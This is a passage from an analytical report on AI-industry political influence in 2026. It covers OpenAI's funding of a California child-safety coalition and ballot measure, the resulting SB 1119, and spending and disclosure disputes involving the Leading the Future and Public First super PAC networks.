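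In March a group of child-safety, civil-society and technology policy organisations asked OpenAI in a letter to withdraw the measure completely. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of the signatories, objected in its summary of the letter that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it set a precedent for companies to write the rules on harms they had caused (EPIC, 2026).

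The complaint about lawsuits could mean that the measure dropped a proposed right to sue or that it would have taken away an existing one. The second would be much worse for families. Without a new right, they could still sue as before, and at least seven had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. But SB 243, for example, lets people sue if a violation of that law injures them, and a constitutional amendment with its own system of enforcement might have displaced that right. Common Sense Media's announcement lists no restriction on existing lawsuits, but a sponsor would have little reason to advertise one. EPIC does not explain how the measure would have restricted lawsuits.

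The letter also cited OpenAI's own disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That figure counts everyone who raises the subject, including some who may get help from the answer, so it does not measure how many were harmed. The lawsuits are better evidence of harm, although their claims were still allegations.

"A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the letter said. OpenAI evidently had some say over the text, since Common Sense Media had given up the private right of action in the merger, though Common Sense Media could reply that it had written the rules itself. Companies also have a say over many bills, but opponents can testify at legislative hearings and propose amendments. A ballot measure's wording is fixed once its backers start collecting signatures, and everyone else can only vote yes or no.

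State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, raised another objection, telling KQED that putting the rules in the constitution would make them too hard to revise. Only another statewide vote can change a constitutional amendment. That seems a strong argument against writing detailed chatbot rules this way, whoever pays for the campaign, because the products change every few months. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, was pleased that the two sides had joined forces but said the Legislature's role had not changed.

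Critics disagreed about age assurance. Zukas and Gizmodo suspected OpenAI of self-interest because its chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, a company that sells age verification. But some advocacy groups said in an open letter that the measure would undermine age verification.

Altman's role at World is a conflict of interest, but the provision can be explained without it. Common Sense Media had supported an age-verification mandate the previous year, and OpenAI had a much more direct interest in who could sue it. Zukas writes for Mysterium VPN, which also has a commercial interest, since people use VPNs to avoid online age checks.

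### The pause and the emails

Common Sense Media met with the measure's opponents in February. The backers then put the measure on hold and tried to negotiate with the Legislature instead. Steyer had told Axios in January that he would prefer a bill, because passing one quickly would save the cost of a ballot campaign. The March letter asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully because it was only on hold.

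Three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee on 8 January, the day before the merger became public. The committee launched publicly on 17 March as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, with 14 member organisations. EPIC published its criticism of the measure the same day.

On 1 April the *San Francisco Standard* reported how the coalition looked for members. Zukas, Wilkins and Gizmodo summarise that report. The coalition did its outreach in two stages and disclosed less in the second.

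In February, child-safety groups received emails seeking their support for the ballot measure, which was described as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer. Common Sense Media, which the groups were likely to trust, did sponsor the measure, but the description omitted OpenAI, which was funding it.

In March, public affairs firms working for the coalition emailed groups to ask them to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety", and presented the effort as community-led. The emails did not mention OpenAI and no longer included the small print. Zukas reports that neither the coalition's homepage nor its membership page named the company, although the *Standard* found that OpenAI supplied all of the coalition's money.

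Two of the 14 members resigned after learning about OpenAI's involvement. A third organisation learned of it only when the *Standard* called. Josh Golin, the executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out before joining and declined. He said he did not want OpenAI to "write their own rules" for how it deals with children. An unnamed nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading" but did not accuse the senders of lying.

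The emails also named some Assembly members' offices as collaborators. The members told the *Standard* that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill, and one office did not know who belonged to it. If the *Standard*'s account is right, the coalition was using legislators' credibility to recruit nonprofits that could help it influence the legislature.

OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions before publication, and none of the summaries quotes a reply from the company or the coalition. In defense of the arrangement, the other 11 members did not publicly complain. Some may have known about OpenAI's involvement from the beginning, and others may have thought good rules for children were worth supporting regardless of who paid.

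Wilkins' headline goes too far in claiming that OpenAI had secretly funded the nonprofits' own work. The article describes OpenAI paying for a coalition that then asked nonprofits for endorsements, and it reports no payments to the nonprofits. This makes it easier to understand why the groups didn't know about OpenAI's role, since an organisation that lends its name without receiving any money may not think to ask about funding.

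### Who could have known about OpenAI

The state, the public and the organisations that received the emails each had different information.

Political committees must register with the state and report their donors, so California officials could find out who had formed and was funding the coalition. Anyone else could look up the same records if they knew the committee existed and thought to check its donors.

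OpenAI's support for the ballot measure had been public since 9 January. The company announced it jointly with Common Sense Media, Lehane spoke to reporters, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the pledge. OpenAI's relationship with the coalition was less clear. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises an NBC Bay Area report in which OpenAI was "joining forces with" a group that would bring together parents, teachers and community organisations. Viewers would have learned that OpenAI was involved, but might have assumed it had joined someone else's movement, when in fact OpenAI's own lawyers had founded the group.

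The recipients of the emails were the easiest to mislead. The director of a small charity who received the February message might trust Common Sense Media, agree that chatbots should be safer for children, and not read the small print on the flyer. In March she would get a request to endorse some general principles. She could find OpenAI within a minute by searching for the ballot measure online, but the March request was no longer about a ballot measure. On the coalition's website, she would find a list of organisations much like her own.

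Tom Lyon, a professor at the University of Michigan who studies corporate political influence, reviewed the website and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". That seems right for the website and the March emails, but it doesn't fit the January announcement, in which OpenAI appeared under its own name. The coalition had hardly any independence from OpenAI, which founded it and was its only funder.

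The omission could matter even though the principles were fairly uncontroversial and the groups that endorsed them presumably agreed with them. Because the principles were vague, a lobbyist could show legislators a list of 14 child-safety organisations while arguing for a bill that lets only the attorney general enforce the rules, a clause that some of those organisations might strongly oppose. An organisation that knew OpenAI was paying would have had a good reason to ask about lawsuits before it signed.

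### Whether the ballot rules still applied

California's Political Reform Act requires a group that raises $2,000 or more in a year to support or oppose a ballot measure to register as a committee and name everyone who gives $100 or more. This duty can begin well before a measure qualifies for the ballot, because the Act also covers measures that people intend to put to a vote. A committee formed mainly for a state measure must report a contribution of $5,000 or more within ten business days and, during the last 90 days before the election, one of $1,000 or more within 24 hours.

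The committee's ads must also state who paid for them and name its largest donors of $50,000 or more, up to three. This requirement is meant to stop companies from campaigning behind an appealing committee name. If OpenAI had paid even a small part of its pledge, it would have been the only donor listed.

The February flyer promoted a ballot measure, so it fell under these rules, and Zukas describes its small print as legally required. It is less clear whether the email that carried the flyer counted as an ad. The Act's definition covers "general or public" communications, which probably excludes a personal message to one charity's director but might include the same message sent to several hundred charities. Elsewhere, the Act treats more than 200 similar emails in a month as a mass mailing, but none of the summaries of the *Standard*'s report gives the number of emails.

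A regulator would probably have concluded that the top-funder rule no longer covered the coalition's emails by March. The rule applies only to ads that support or oppose a candidate or a measure. The emails asked for endorsements of principles, not for votes or petition signatures, and OpenAI was by then pursuing a bill. Someone could argue that the rule still applied because the measure had not been withdrawn, the coalition shared the measure's name, and the principles resembled its contents. None of the summaries mentions a ruling on the question.

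After the change of plan, the coalition still had to report its donors, because a registered committee must keep filing until it closes, even if it has stopped working on the measure it was set up for. A reporter could therefore still have looked up the donors in March, but the coalition's emails to charities did not name any funder.

California's lobbying rules became more relevant once the campaign moved to the Legislature. OpenAI would have had to report any sizeable payment to the coalition for influencing legislation, but its quarterly report was not due until 30 April, too late to help a charity deciding in March whether to sign. Requests to endorse general principles might not count as lobbying if the emails did not ask anyone to contact an official. The special rule for lobbying coalitions probably didn't apply either, because OpenAI was the only funder.

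Moving from the ballot to the Legislature therefore seems to have removed the only rule that had made OpenAI's name visible to the organisations it wanted to recruit. There is no evidence that OpenAI made the move for this reason. Steyer and many of the measure's critics had wanted a bill from the start.

### SB 1119

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119, the bill that replaced the measure. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving advice from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

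OpenAI supported the bill in its own name. On 28 August 2026, its vice president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Newsom on company letterhead. In the letter, OpenAI (2026) took credit for "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" and did not mention the coalition. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety.

The table compares the new law with the ballot measure, using the published summaries by Common Sense Media, Axios, KQED, OpenAI and Lecher.

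| Subject | Ballot measure, January 2026 | SB 1119, signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Companies must distinguish children from adults | Companies must determine a user's age |
| Audits | Independent, with reports to the attorney general | Independent |
| Self-harm | Alerts to parents if a child shows signs of it | Alerts to parents if a chatbot detects a threat of it, and built-in mental health resources |
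| Time spent | Parents can limit it | The law sets limits for minors |
| Advertising | None aimed at children | Limits on targeted ads |
| Liability | The attorney general investigates and seeks penalties | Companies could face legal liability if they fail to act |
| Legal form | Constitutional amendment | Ordinary statute |

Most of the measure's main ideas survived in some form. The critics also got the procedure they had asked for, since elected legislators wrote the rules and can revise them. The result on lawsuits is less certain, because Lecher's reference to legal liability could mean lawsuits by families, enforcement by the state, or both.

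OpenAI had good commercial reasons to support SB 1119. Its letter describes ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls, break reminders and stricter defaults on self-harm and sexual content. The company says users it identifies as 13 to 17 get this version automatically. A law that requires similar features costs OpenAI relatively little and makes its competitors build them too.

The letter also suggests that OpenAI wanted to protect memory, the function that lets a chatbot recall earlier conversations. In it, OpenAI praises legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory" and says memory helps its safeguards recognise worrying patterns over time. Memory can also make a chatbot feel more like a friend, which is one of the concerns critics have about companion products. Among the provisions it supports, OpenAI lists age checks, audits and parental tools, but not the legal time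 limits or the liability that Lecher describes. A letter of support need not cover every clause, but these two would probably be expensive for a chatbot company.

The coalition probably did little to produce the law. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had each written a chatbot bill in 2025, and in January both insisted that the Legislature should deal with the subject. Two months before the coalition's debut, Steyer already expected legislators to introduce a comparable package "very soon". The ballot measure probably had more influence than the emails. It gave legislators a reason to act before voters could put rules in the constitution, where the Legislature would be unable to change them, though the pause in February must have weakened that threat.

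OpenAI's public support may have mattered more than either. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 after the industry fought it, and a governor takes less political risk by signing a bill that the best-known chatbot company has endorsed. But OpenAI may have endorsed SB 1119 because it saw that some bill was going to pass. In its letter, OpenAI already anticipates later changes, suggesting that "continued study and collaboration" would provide opportunities to improve key provisions.

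## Industry super PACs in the 2026 elections

Election spending affects legislation less directly than a ballot measure, which lets voters decide on a law. It works by changing who the legislators are or what consequences they expect from their votes. A donor can help a friendlier candidate win a seat, which changes one vote. The donor can also reward legislators who cooperate and spend heavily against one who doesn't, hoping to influence many others.

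Deterring legislators can be much cheaper than replacing them. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC network, spent $8.2 million against a single candidate in 2026. That is about $15,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress, all of whom could read about it in the news. Unspent money can also deter legislators, because none of them knows whose race it will go to. But the threat works only if legislators believe that the group might target them and that its ads would hurt them.

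The AI industry took the idea for its super PACs from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says Fairshake's method is to raise a very large fund, use it to punish candidates who favour regulation the industry opposes, and give to allies and potential allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). In an article republished by ArcaMax, Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress said the crypto industry had realised "there's no substitute for building up political power". Leading the Future openly copied Fairshake and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed.

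By the end of June 2026, Leading the Future and its main rival had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates, according to CNBC's (2026) review of federal filings. Congress was drafting its first national AI law while the groups were spending this money.

### Leading the Future's committees and donors

Leading the Future, which wants light regulation of AI and a single national law that would override state laws, registered with the FEC in August 2025. By late April 2026 it had not bought any election ads itself. Instead it had transferred $10 million each to American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats, according to a Campaign Legal Center (2026) complaint to the FEC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each committee received another $10 million in the second quarter. A third committee,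 Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centres in mid-October.

American Mission and Think Big have almost identical mission statements. With two committees, the network can appeal to Republican voters in one district and Democratic voters in another without putting the same sponsor's name on both ads. By Citation Needed's count, Think Big spent $18.7 million, American Mission $16.3 million and Building the Future $2.5 million on federal races.

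Leading the Future, the network's lead committee, raised $75.1 million, all but $100,000 of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, partners at Andreessen Horowitz, gave about two-thirds of the total: each contributed $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. The AI company Perplexity gave the remaining $100,000. Think Big also received $500,000 from Ron Conway, the investor who held a fundraiser for Governor Hochul before she rewrote the RAISE Act. By the tests in the first section, the network has almost no independence from its donors.

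Published totals for the network differ. The Campaign Legal Center puts the network's funding at more than $125 million, but that figure includes $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz personally and another $50 million from their firm. These look like the same $50 million counted twice, since a total of $75.1 million is too small to include both. In April the network announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

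About $60 million of the $140 million does not appear in the super PACs' receipts. It may be pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, the affiliated nonprofit, which had about $50 million in August and does not name its donors. Most of the roughly $100 million the network reportedly had at its launch in August 2025 was probably also pledges, since the large gifts listed for that month total only $25 million.

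OpenAI says it has given nothing to the Leading the Future network, though news reports often describe the group as linked to the company, and Citation Needed's tracker lists the Brockmans' $25 million under "related companies", as if an AI company had given it. The super PACs' filings are consistent with OpenAI's statement, but they wouldn't show a company's gift to Build American AI. A gift from OpenAI would commit the company to the campaign, whereas Brockman can spend his own money on a cause that OpenAI does not support. But his wealth and his stake in AI law come largely from OpenAI, so a legislator who wants to stay on good terms with the company may see little difference.

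OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). He may have disagreed with Brockman's approach or wanted to keep the company away from an unpopular campaign.

The same caution applies to Palantir, a data analytics company. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) names Palantir's leaders among the network's funders. The money it identifies is a $250,000 contribution to American Mission from a firm that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders.

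### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in 2026 for Representative Jerry Nadler's Manhattan seat. Leading the Future made him its main target. It had spent a little over $2.4 million on ads against him by early May, and about $8.2 million by the end of the race. Most of the spending came in the last seven weeks before the Democratic primary on 23 June.

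Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent even more to support Bores. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million in his favour. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports about $15 million for Public First. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from all the super PACs that favoured AI safety. These totals probably differ because they cover different committees, but all of them show far more AI money supporting Bores than opposing him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

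Bores finished second in a field of five, a few thousand votes behind Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote.

The $8.2 million achieved very little if the aim was to send Congress someone friendlier to the industry. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

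In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, said the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates, because one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought whichever side won would use the victory as a threat.

It is less clear what other candidates learned from the race. A state legislator considering sponsoring a strict AI bill might expect the industry to spend $8 million against her if she later ran for Congress. But she might also expect a rival network to spend more than that to defend her, and she could see that the attacks had made Bores nationally known. Bores told *The Intercept* that he thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

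Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, said that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin has an interest in that conclusion. Candidates often poll badly until voters learn who they are, and at least $13 million of supportive spending would help introduce Bores to them. It isn't possible to tell how much of his rise came from the backlash and how much from that spending.

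Leading the Future co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favour a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with its strategy thought it unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to a news article on Encode AI's website. The spending records support that prediction. Citation Needed lists $8.2 million in total spending by the network to oppose candidates, the same as its figure for Bores alone. A legislator who noticed that the network had attacked one person and then stopped would have less reason to fear being next.

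In the same week, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who had campaigned openly against AI super PACs, won his race for the state Senate. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill. His win shows that a legislator in a conservative state can take on the industry without ending their career. But a legislator who quietly abandoned a bill would attract no such coverage, which makes deterrence hard to measure.

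### Ads that do not mention AI

A viewer could easily have watched these groups' ads without learning of any connection to AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. In one, Think Big told voters they could trust Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA". An ad supporting Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "MAGA warrior".

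The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million by April supporting at least seven Texas candidates for Congress, including Gober. Most of the ads there did not mention AI, and the committees had names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. Both of those belong to Public First's network, so opponents of regulation are not the only ones doing this. The ArcaMax article also reports that both networks largely avoided the subject of AI. None of these reports gives the exact share of ads across the whole campaign that left AI out.

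*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes one exception, an ad that a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran in the Kansas Senate race. The ad promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

Leaving AI out of ads is sensible campaigning, because few people choose a member of Congress mainly for their views on AI regulation and the technology is unpopular. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. Interest groups of all kinds advertise on whatever subject will move voters, and federal law does not require an ad to explain why its sponsor cares about the race.

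The candidate, however, usually knows why the money came. If McAdams wins with the help of $1.1 million from Think Big, he will know that the committee wants a single national AI law, even if his voters don't know it. Voters who see a law they dislike two years later will have trouble connecting it to the ad.

Voters could have found the connection in the FEC's records, but not in one step. The ad names Think Big, whose report shows that most of its money came from Leading the Future. Only Leading the Future's own report lists Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. This is still much better disclosure than a 501(c)(4) provides, since the original donors appear in a public record before the election. But few voters are likely to look up two committees because of a 30-second ad about Donald Trump.

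### The general election

The Leading the Future and Public First networks became much more cautious after the primaries, on which they had spent $50.7 million, mostly in races where the outcome was in doubt. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, while its network had reported $34 million in cash. It eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan.

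A group that leaves $20 million unspent during an election that decides control of Congress probably doesn't think more ads would have done much good, though the money could be useful in 2028 or in the next dispute over a bill. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told *The Intercept* that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

Judging the results requires separating close races from safe ones. *Election results* (White) counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning towards one party. If they rated it likely or solid for one party, it counts money for the favourite as backing a winner. The table lists the two networks' spending in some of the closest contests, using figures from Sataua, White and Citation Needed. The figures include some money spent on the same candidates' primaries.

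| Race | Network and amount | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million | For Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 | For Aaron Flint (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, $260,000 | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Won |
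| Florida 25th District | Public First, $857,000 | For Scott Singer (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 | For Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $274,000 | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

About 4% of the money Leading the Future spent on these candidates went to the one who won. Public First spent about a third of its money on the winning side. But the candidates' party explains these results better than their views on AI do. Democrats won six of the seven races in the table, and the exception was Nebraska, where Ricketts's main opponent was an independent. Both networks backed Republicans who lost, and they backed opposing candidates in Florida, where the Democrat won.

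South Carolina is the strongest evidence of a backlash against AI money. Annie Andrews beat Graham by 51.1% to 46.7% after calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews told voters about the super PACs' support, which an ad about taxes or patriotism would have left out, and made it a reason to vote against Graham. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reports. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thinks opposition to data centres helped to shape several important races. But Republicans also lost Senate races in Ohio, Iowa, Kansas and Texas that night, so Graham might well have lost without the nickname.

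Leading the Future was exposed to the Republicans' losses partly by choice, since it spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. *Newsweek* rated members of Congress on data centres from one (sceptical) to five (enthusiastic). Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so an industry looking for allies on data centres would mostly find them among Republicans.

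Public First, a rival group whose own Republican candidates in Florida and Alabama also lost, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White is also critical. Crypto or AI super PACs supported the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million behind the losers and $28.3 million behind the winners. However, more than $64 million of the losing money came from the crypto industry's failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. The totals therefore reflect Fairshake's record much more than that of the AI networks.

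The two industries described the results much more favourably, according to White. Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake could raise its success rate by giving small sums to more candidates who were certain to win. The same would be true of any success rate for Leading the Future, which also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

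A super PAC can still gain influence by supporting a candidate who is certain to win. A member with a safe seat may serve for decades and may chair the committee that considers an AI bill. She may remember who helped her, or worry that the same group could support a challenger in her next primary. If Leading the Future wanted goodwill from future committee chairs, supporting safe incumbents was a reasonable plan, but its success will depend on how those members vote in the future.

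### Meta and the state elections

Several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not, so donors have good reason to spend on state elections too. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides of the AI debate were doing so by August. Leading the Future was the only donor to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor. The Campaign Legal Center cites a news report that found Donalds had gained 14 points in the Tampa Bay area and seven in the Panhandle, where the committee concentrated its ads. These gains may not show that the ads worked, because regional results in a state poll usually rest on small samples and Donalds was presumably campaigning there himself.

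Meta set up its own committees for state races, with a reported budget of $65 million, nearly as much as Leading the Future raised from all its donors. CalMatters found in California's filings that Meta put $20 million into its committee there in 2025. Any spending from the other $45 million would have to appear in other states' filings.

A state committee normally reports to the state's election authority, so finding Meta's total spending across the country requires searching each state's records separately. States also use different forms and deadlines. The widely quoted total of $79 million for AI super PACs covers only 68 House and Senate seats, so it excludes Meta's state spending.

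Once a reader has found the right state's filing, though, Meta's committee is easier to trace than Think Big. The donor is a well-known company, and there is no second committee to look up. The money also clearly represents Meta's position, while it is unclear whether Brockman's represents his company's. Meta created and funds the committee, so it isn't independent, but its reports disclose the connection.

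### Payments to two new companies

Federal law requires super PACs to report their donors and their spending, including the name and address of everyone they pay more than $200 in a calendar year and the date, amount and purpose of each payment. These reports let voters see how a committee uses its money and help enforce the ban on coordinating with candidates. For example, a consultant hired by both a super PAC and a candidate could pass the candidate's plans to the super PAC, and the reports would at least show that they shared a consultant.

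On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had hidden their suppliers. Each group had reported paying nearly all its money to a single new company.

| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Company it paid | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Committee's total spending | $6,715,802 | $4,366,188 |
| Paid to the company | $6,499,447 | $4,123,003 |
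| Share of spending | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Company formed | 30 October 2025, in Delaware | 30 October 2025, in Delaware |
| Company's address | A mailbox service in Sparks, Nevada | A mail centre in Reno, Nevada |

The complaint gives two figures for American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge, $4,123,003 and $4,152,882, and says each is 94.4% of the committee's spending. That percentage is correct only for the smaller figure, which covers ads and other election messages. The larger figure includes another $29,879 in overhead and would be 95.1% of spending. The difference does not affect the Center's argument.

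The committees' reports show that Think Big paid Lantern $266,025 for polling on 29 January and made four payments of $555,568 each for digital advertising on 13 February. They don't show who conducted the polls or made the ads. American Mission also reported paying Summit Ridge $2,500 for a "bank fee", although Summit Ridge is a media company.

The Center calls Summit Ridge and Lantern payment clearinghouses. Neither company has a website, and no other federal committee has reported paying either of them. Summit Ridge's only other known client is American Mission Florida, part of the same network. Lantern supposedly provided research, polling, television ads, direct mail, text messages, print ads and several kinds of consulting within weeks of its creation. Campaigns normally hire different specialists for many of those jobs.

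If the Center is right, Lantern and Summit Ridge are pass-through companies that hide the network's suppliers but not its donors, whom the super PACs named. The alleged secrecy is therefore less serious for a voter who wants to know which interests are behind an ad than for anyone checking whether the network and a candidate used the same consultants. Secrecy can also have innocent motives. A Democratic polling firm might fear losing clients who learned that it worked for the AI industry, and a network might not want its rivals to know which firms it uses.

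### The law on ultimate payees

The FEC does not require a committee to report everyone who ultimately receives its money. If a super PAC pays an established advertising agency $1 million to make and place television ads, the agency may pass most of the money to television stations, production crews and actors, but the super PAC only has to name the agency.

That rule comes from a 1983 advisory opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. The FEC relied on the facts that the campaign's media company was separate from the campaign, shared no staff with it, had negotiated its contract with the campaign at arm's length, did not have to devote its full efforts to the campaign, and expected to have other clients.

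The FEC later limited the rule in three cases that the Center cites:

- A company that one of Representative Steve Stockman's campaign officials had started worked mainly for the campaign and used its headquarters. The FEC found probable cause to believe that the campaign should have itemised what the company paid to others.
- Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate, paid a phone-bank firm through his media company. He admitted that he wanted to hide his campaign's association with the firm, which had links to the white supremacist David Duke.
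- Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used one of its vendors to pay Kent Sorenson, an Iowa state senator who supported her. Sorenson did no work for the vendor and took no direction from it, so the FEC concluded that the campaign should have named him as the real recipient.

The network's arrangement looks doubtful under the Mondale opinion. The two companies have no apparent clients outside the network, and they are unlikely to negotiate at arm's length with committees that supply all their income. But the Center has no direct evidence about who owns or runs them, or whether they share staff with the super PACs. The identical formation dates suggest common planning, which would be unsurprising for two committees in the same network. The complaint also doesn't identify any supplier that the network paid through Lantern or Summit Ridge.

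The evidence was clearer in the Jenkins and Bachmann cases because investigators knew who had received the money and what the middleman had done. This complaint is about the missing names themselves. The Center would need an investigation to get them, and it had to persuade the FEC to open one based on circumstantial evidence.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future did not respond to *The Intercept*'s request for comment. The committees' best legal defence would probably be that Lantern and Summit Ridge are real contractors. If the companies choose the pollsters, negotiate prices and supervise the work, they do much the same job as an ordinary agency, even if they are new and have no website.

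The committees could also cite a 2022 case about MAGA PAC. Three commissioners voted to dismiss the complaint, partly because they thought a committee had to name the final recipient only when the first recipient was "merely a conduit". On that view, it might not matter that a company had a single client, as long as it did some work of its own. The Center thinks the commissioners misread the law and has challenged the dismissal in court.

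The network continued the arrangement after the complaint. In May, Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) put the total sent through new Delaware companies at just over $10 million. By late October the total was more than $30 million, *The Intercept* found. Either the network's lawyers were confident the payments were legal, or they did not expect the FEC to act on them soon.

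They would have had good reason for the second belief. The FEC has six seats, and four commissioners must agree before it can open an investigation. It lacked a quorum, so it could not vote on the complaint. Its staff could still publish the committees' reports, which let reporters follow the payments, but nobody had the authority to decide whether those reports were complete. The Center's claims therefore remain allegations, and even a vote to investigate would mean only that the evidence justified a closer look.

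Federal law lets a complainant sue the FEC if it fails to act within 120 days, a period that ended on 2 September. Litigation can take a long time. When the Center filed its complaint about Lantern and Summit Ridge, its lawsuit over the 2022 dismissal had been before an appeals court since December 2022.

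## Groups and funders that campaign for AI regulation

Groups that want stricter AI laws also use nonprofits, super PACs and issue ads. The largest, Public First, is the network that backed Alex Bores, and it discloses less about its election donors than Leading the Future does. Former House members Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded it in late 2025 to support candidates and policies that would regulate AI, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

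### Public First's nonprofit and super PACs

The network's parent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). It has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and a bipartisan one called Public First. Leading the Future divides its committees by party in much the same way.

Public First Action wants AI developers to be more open about how they manage risks. It supports a federal AI law but opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. It also favours export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

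The table uses federal filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

| Super PAC | Raised by 30 September 2026 | Amount from Public First Action | Independent expenditures by 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | None |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | $18.5 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $7.9 million |

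The three super PACs raised about $29.7 million, excluding about $4.35 million that the Public First super PAC passed to the other two, which would otherwise be counted twice. Public First Action gave $24.3 million of that total (82%), so a voter who looks up the donors behind a Jobs and Democracy ad will mostly find only the nonprofit's name. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists only $12.9 million raised but $23.3 million spent, so its record of the network's receipts is probably incomplete.

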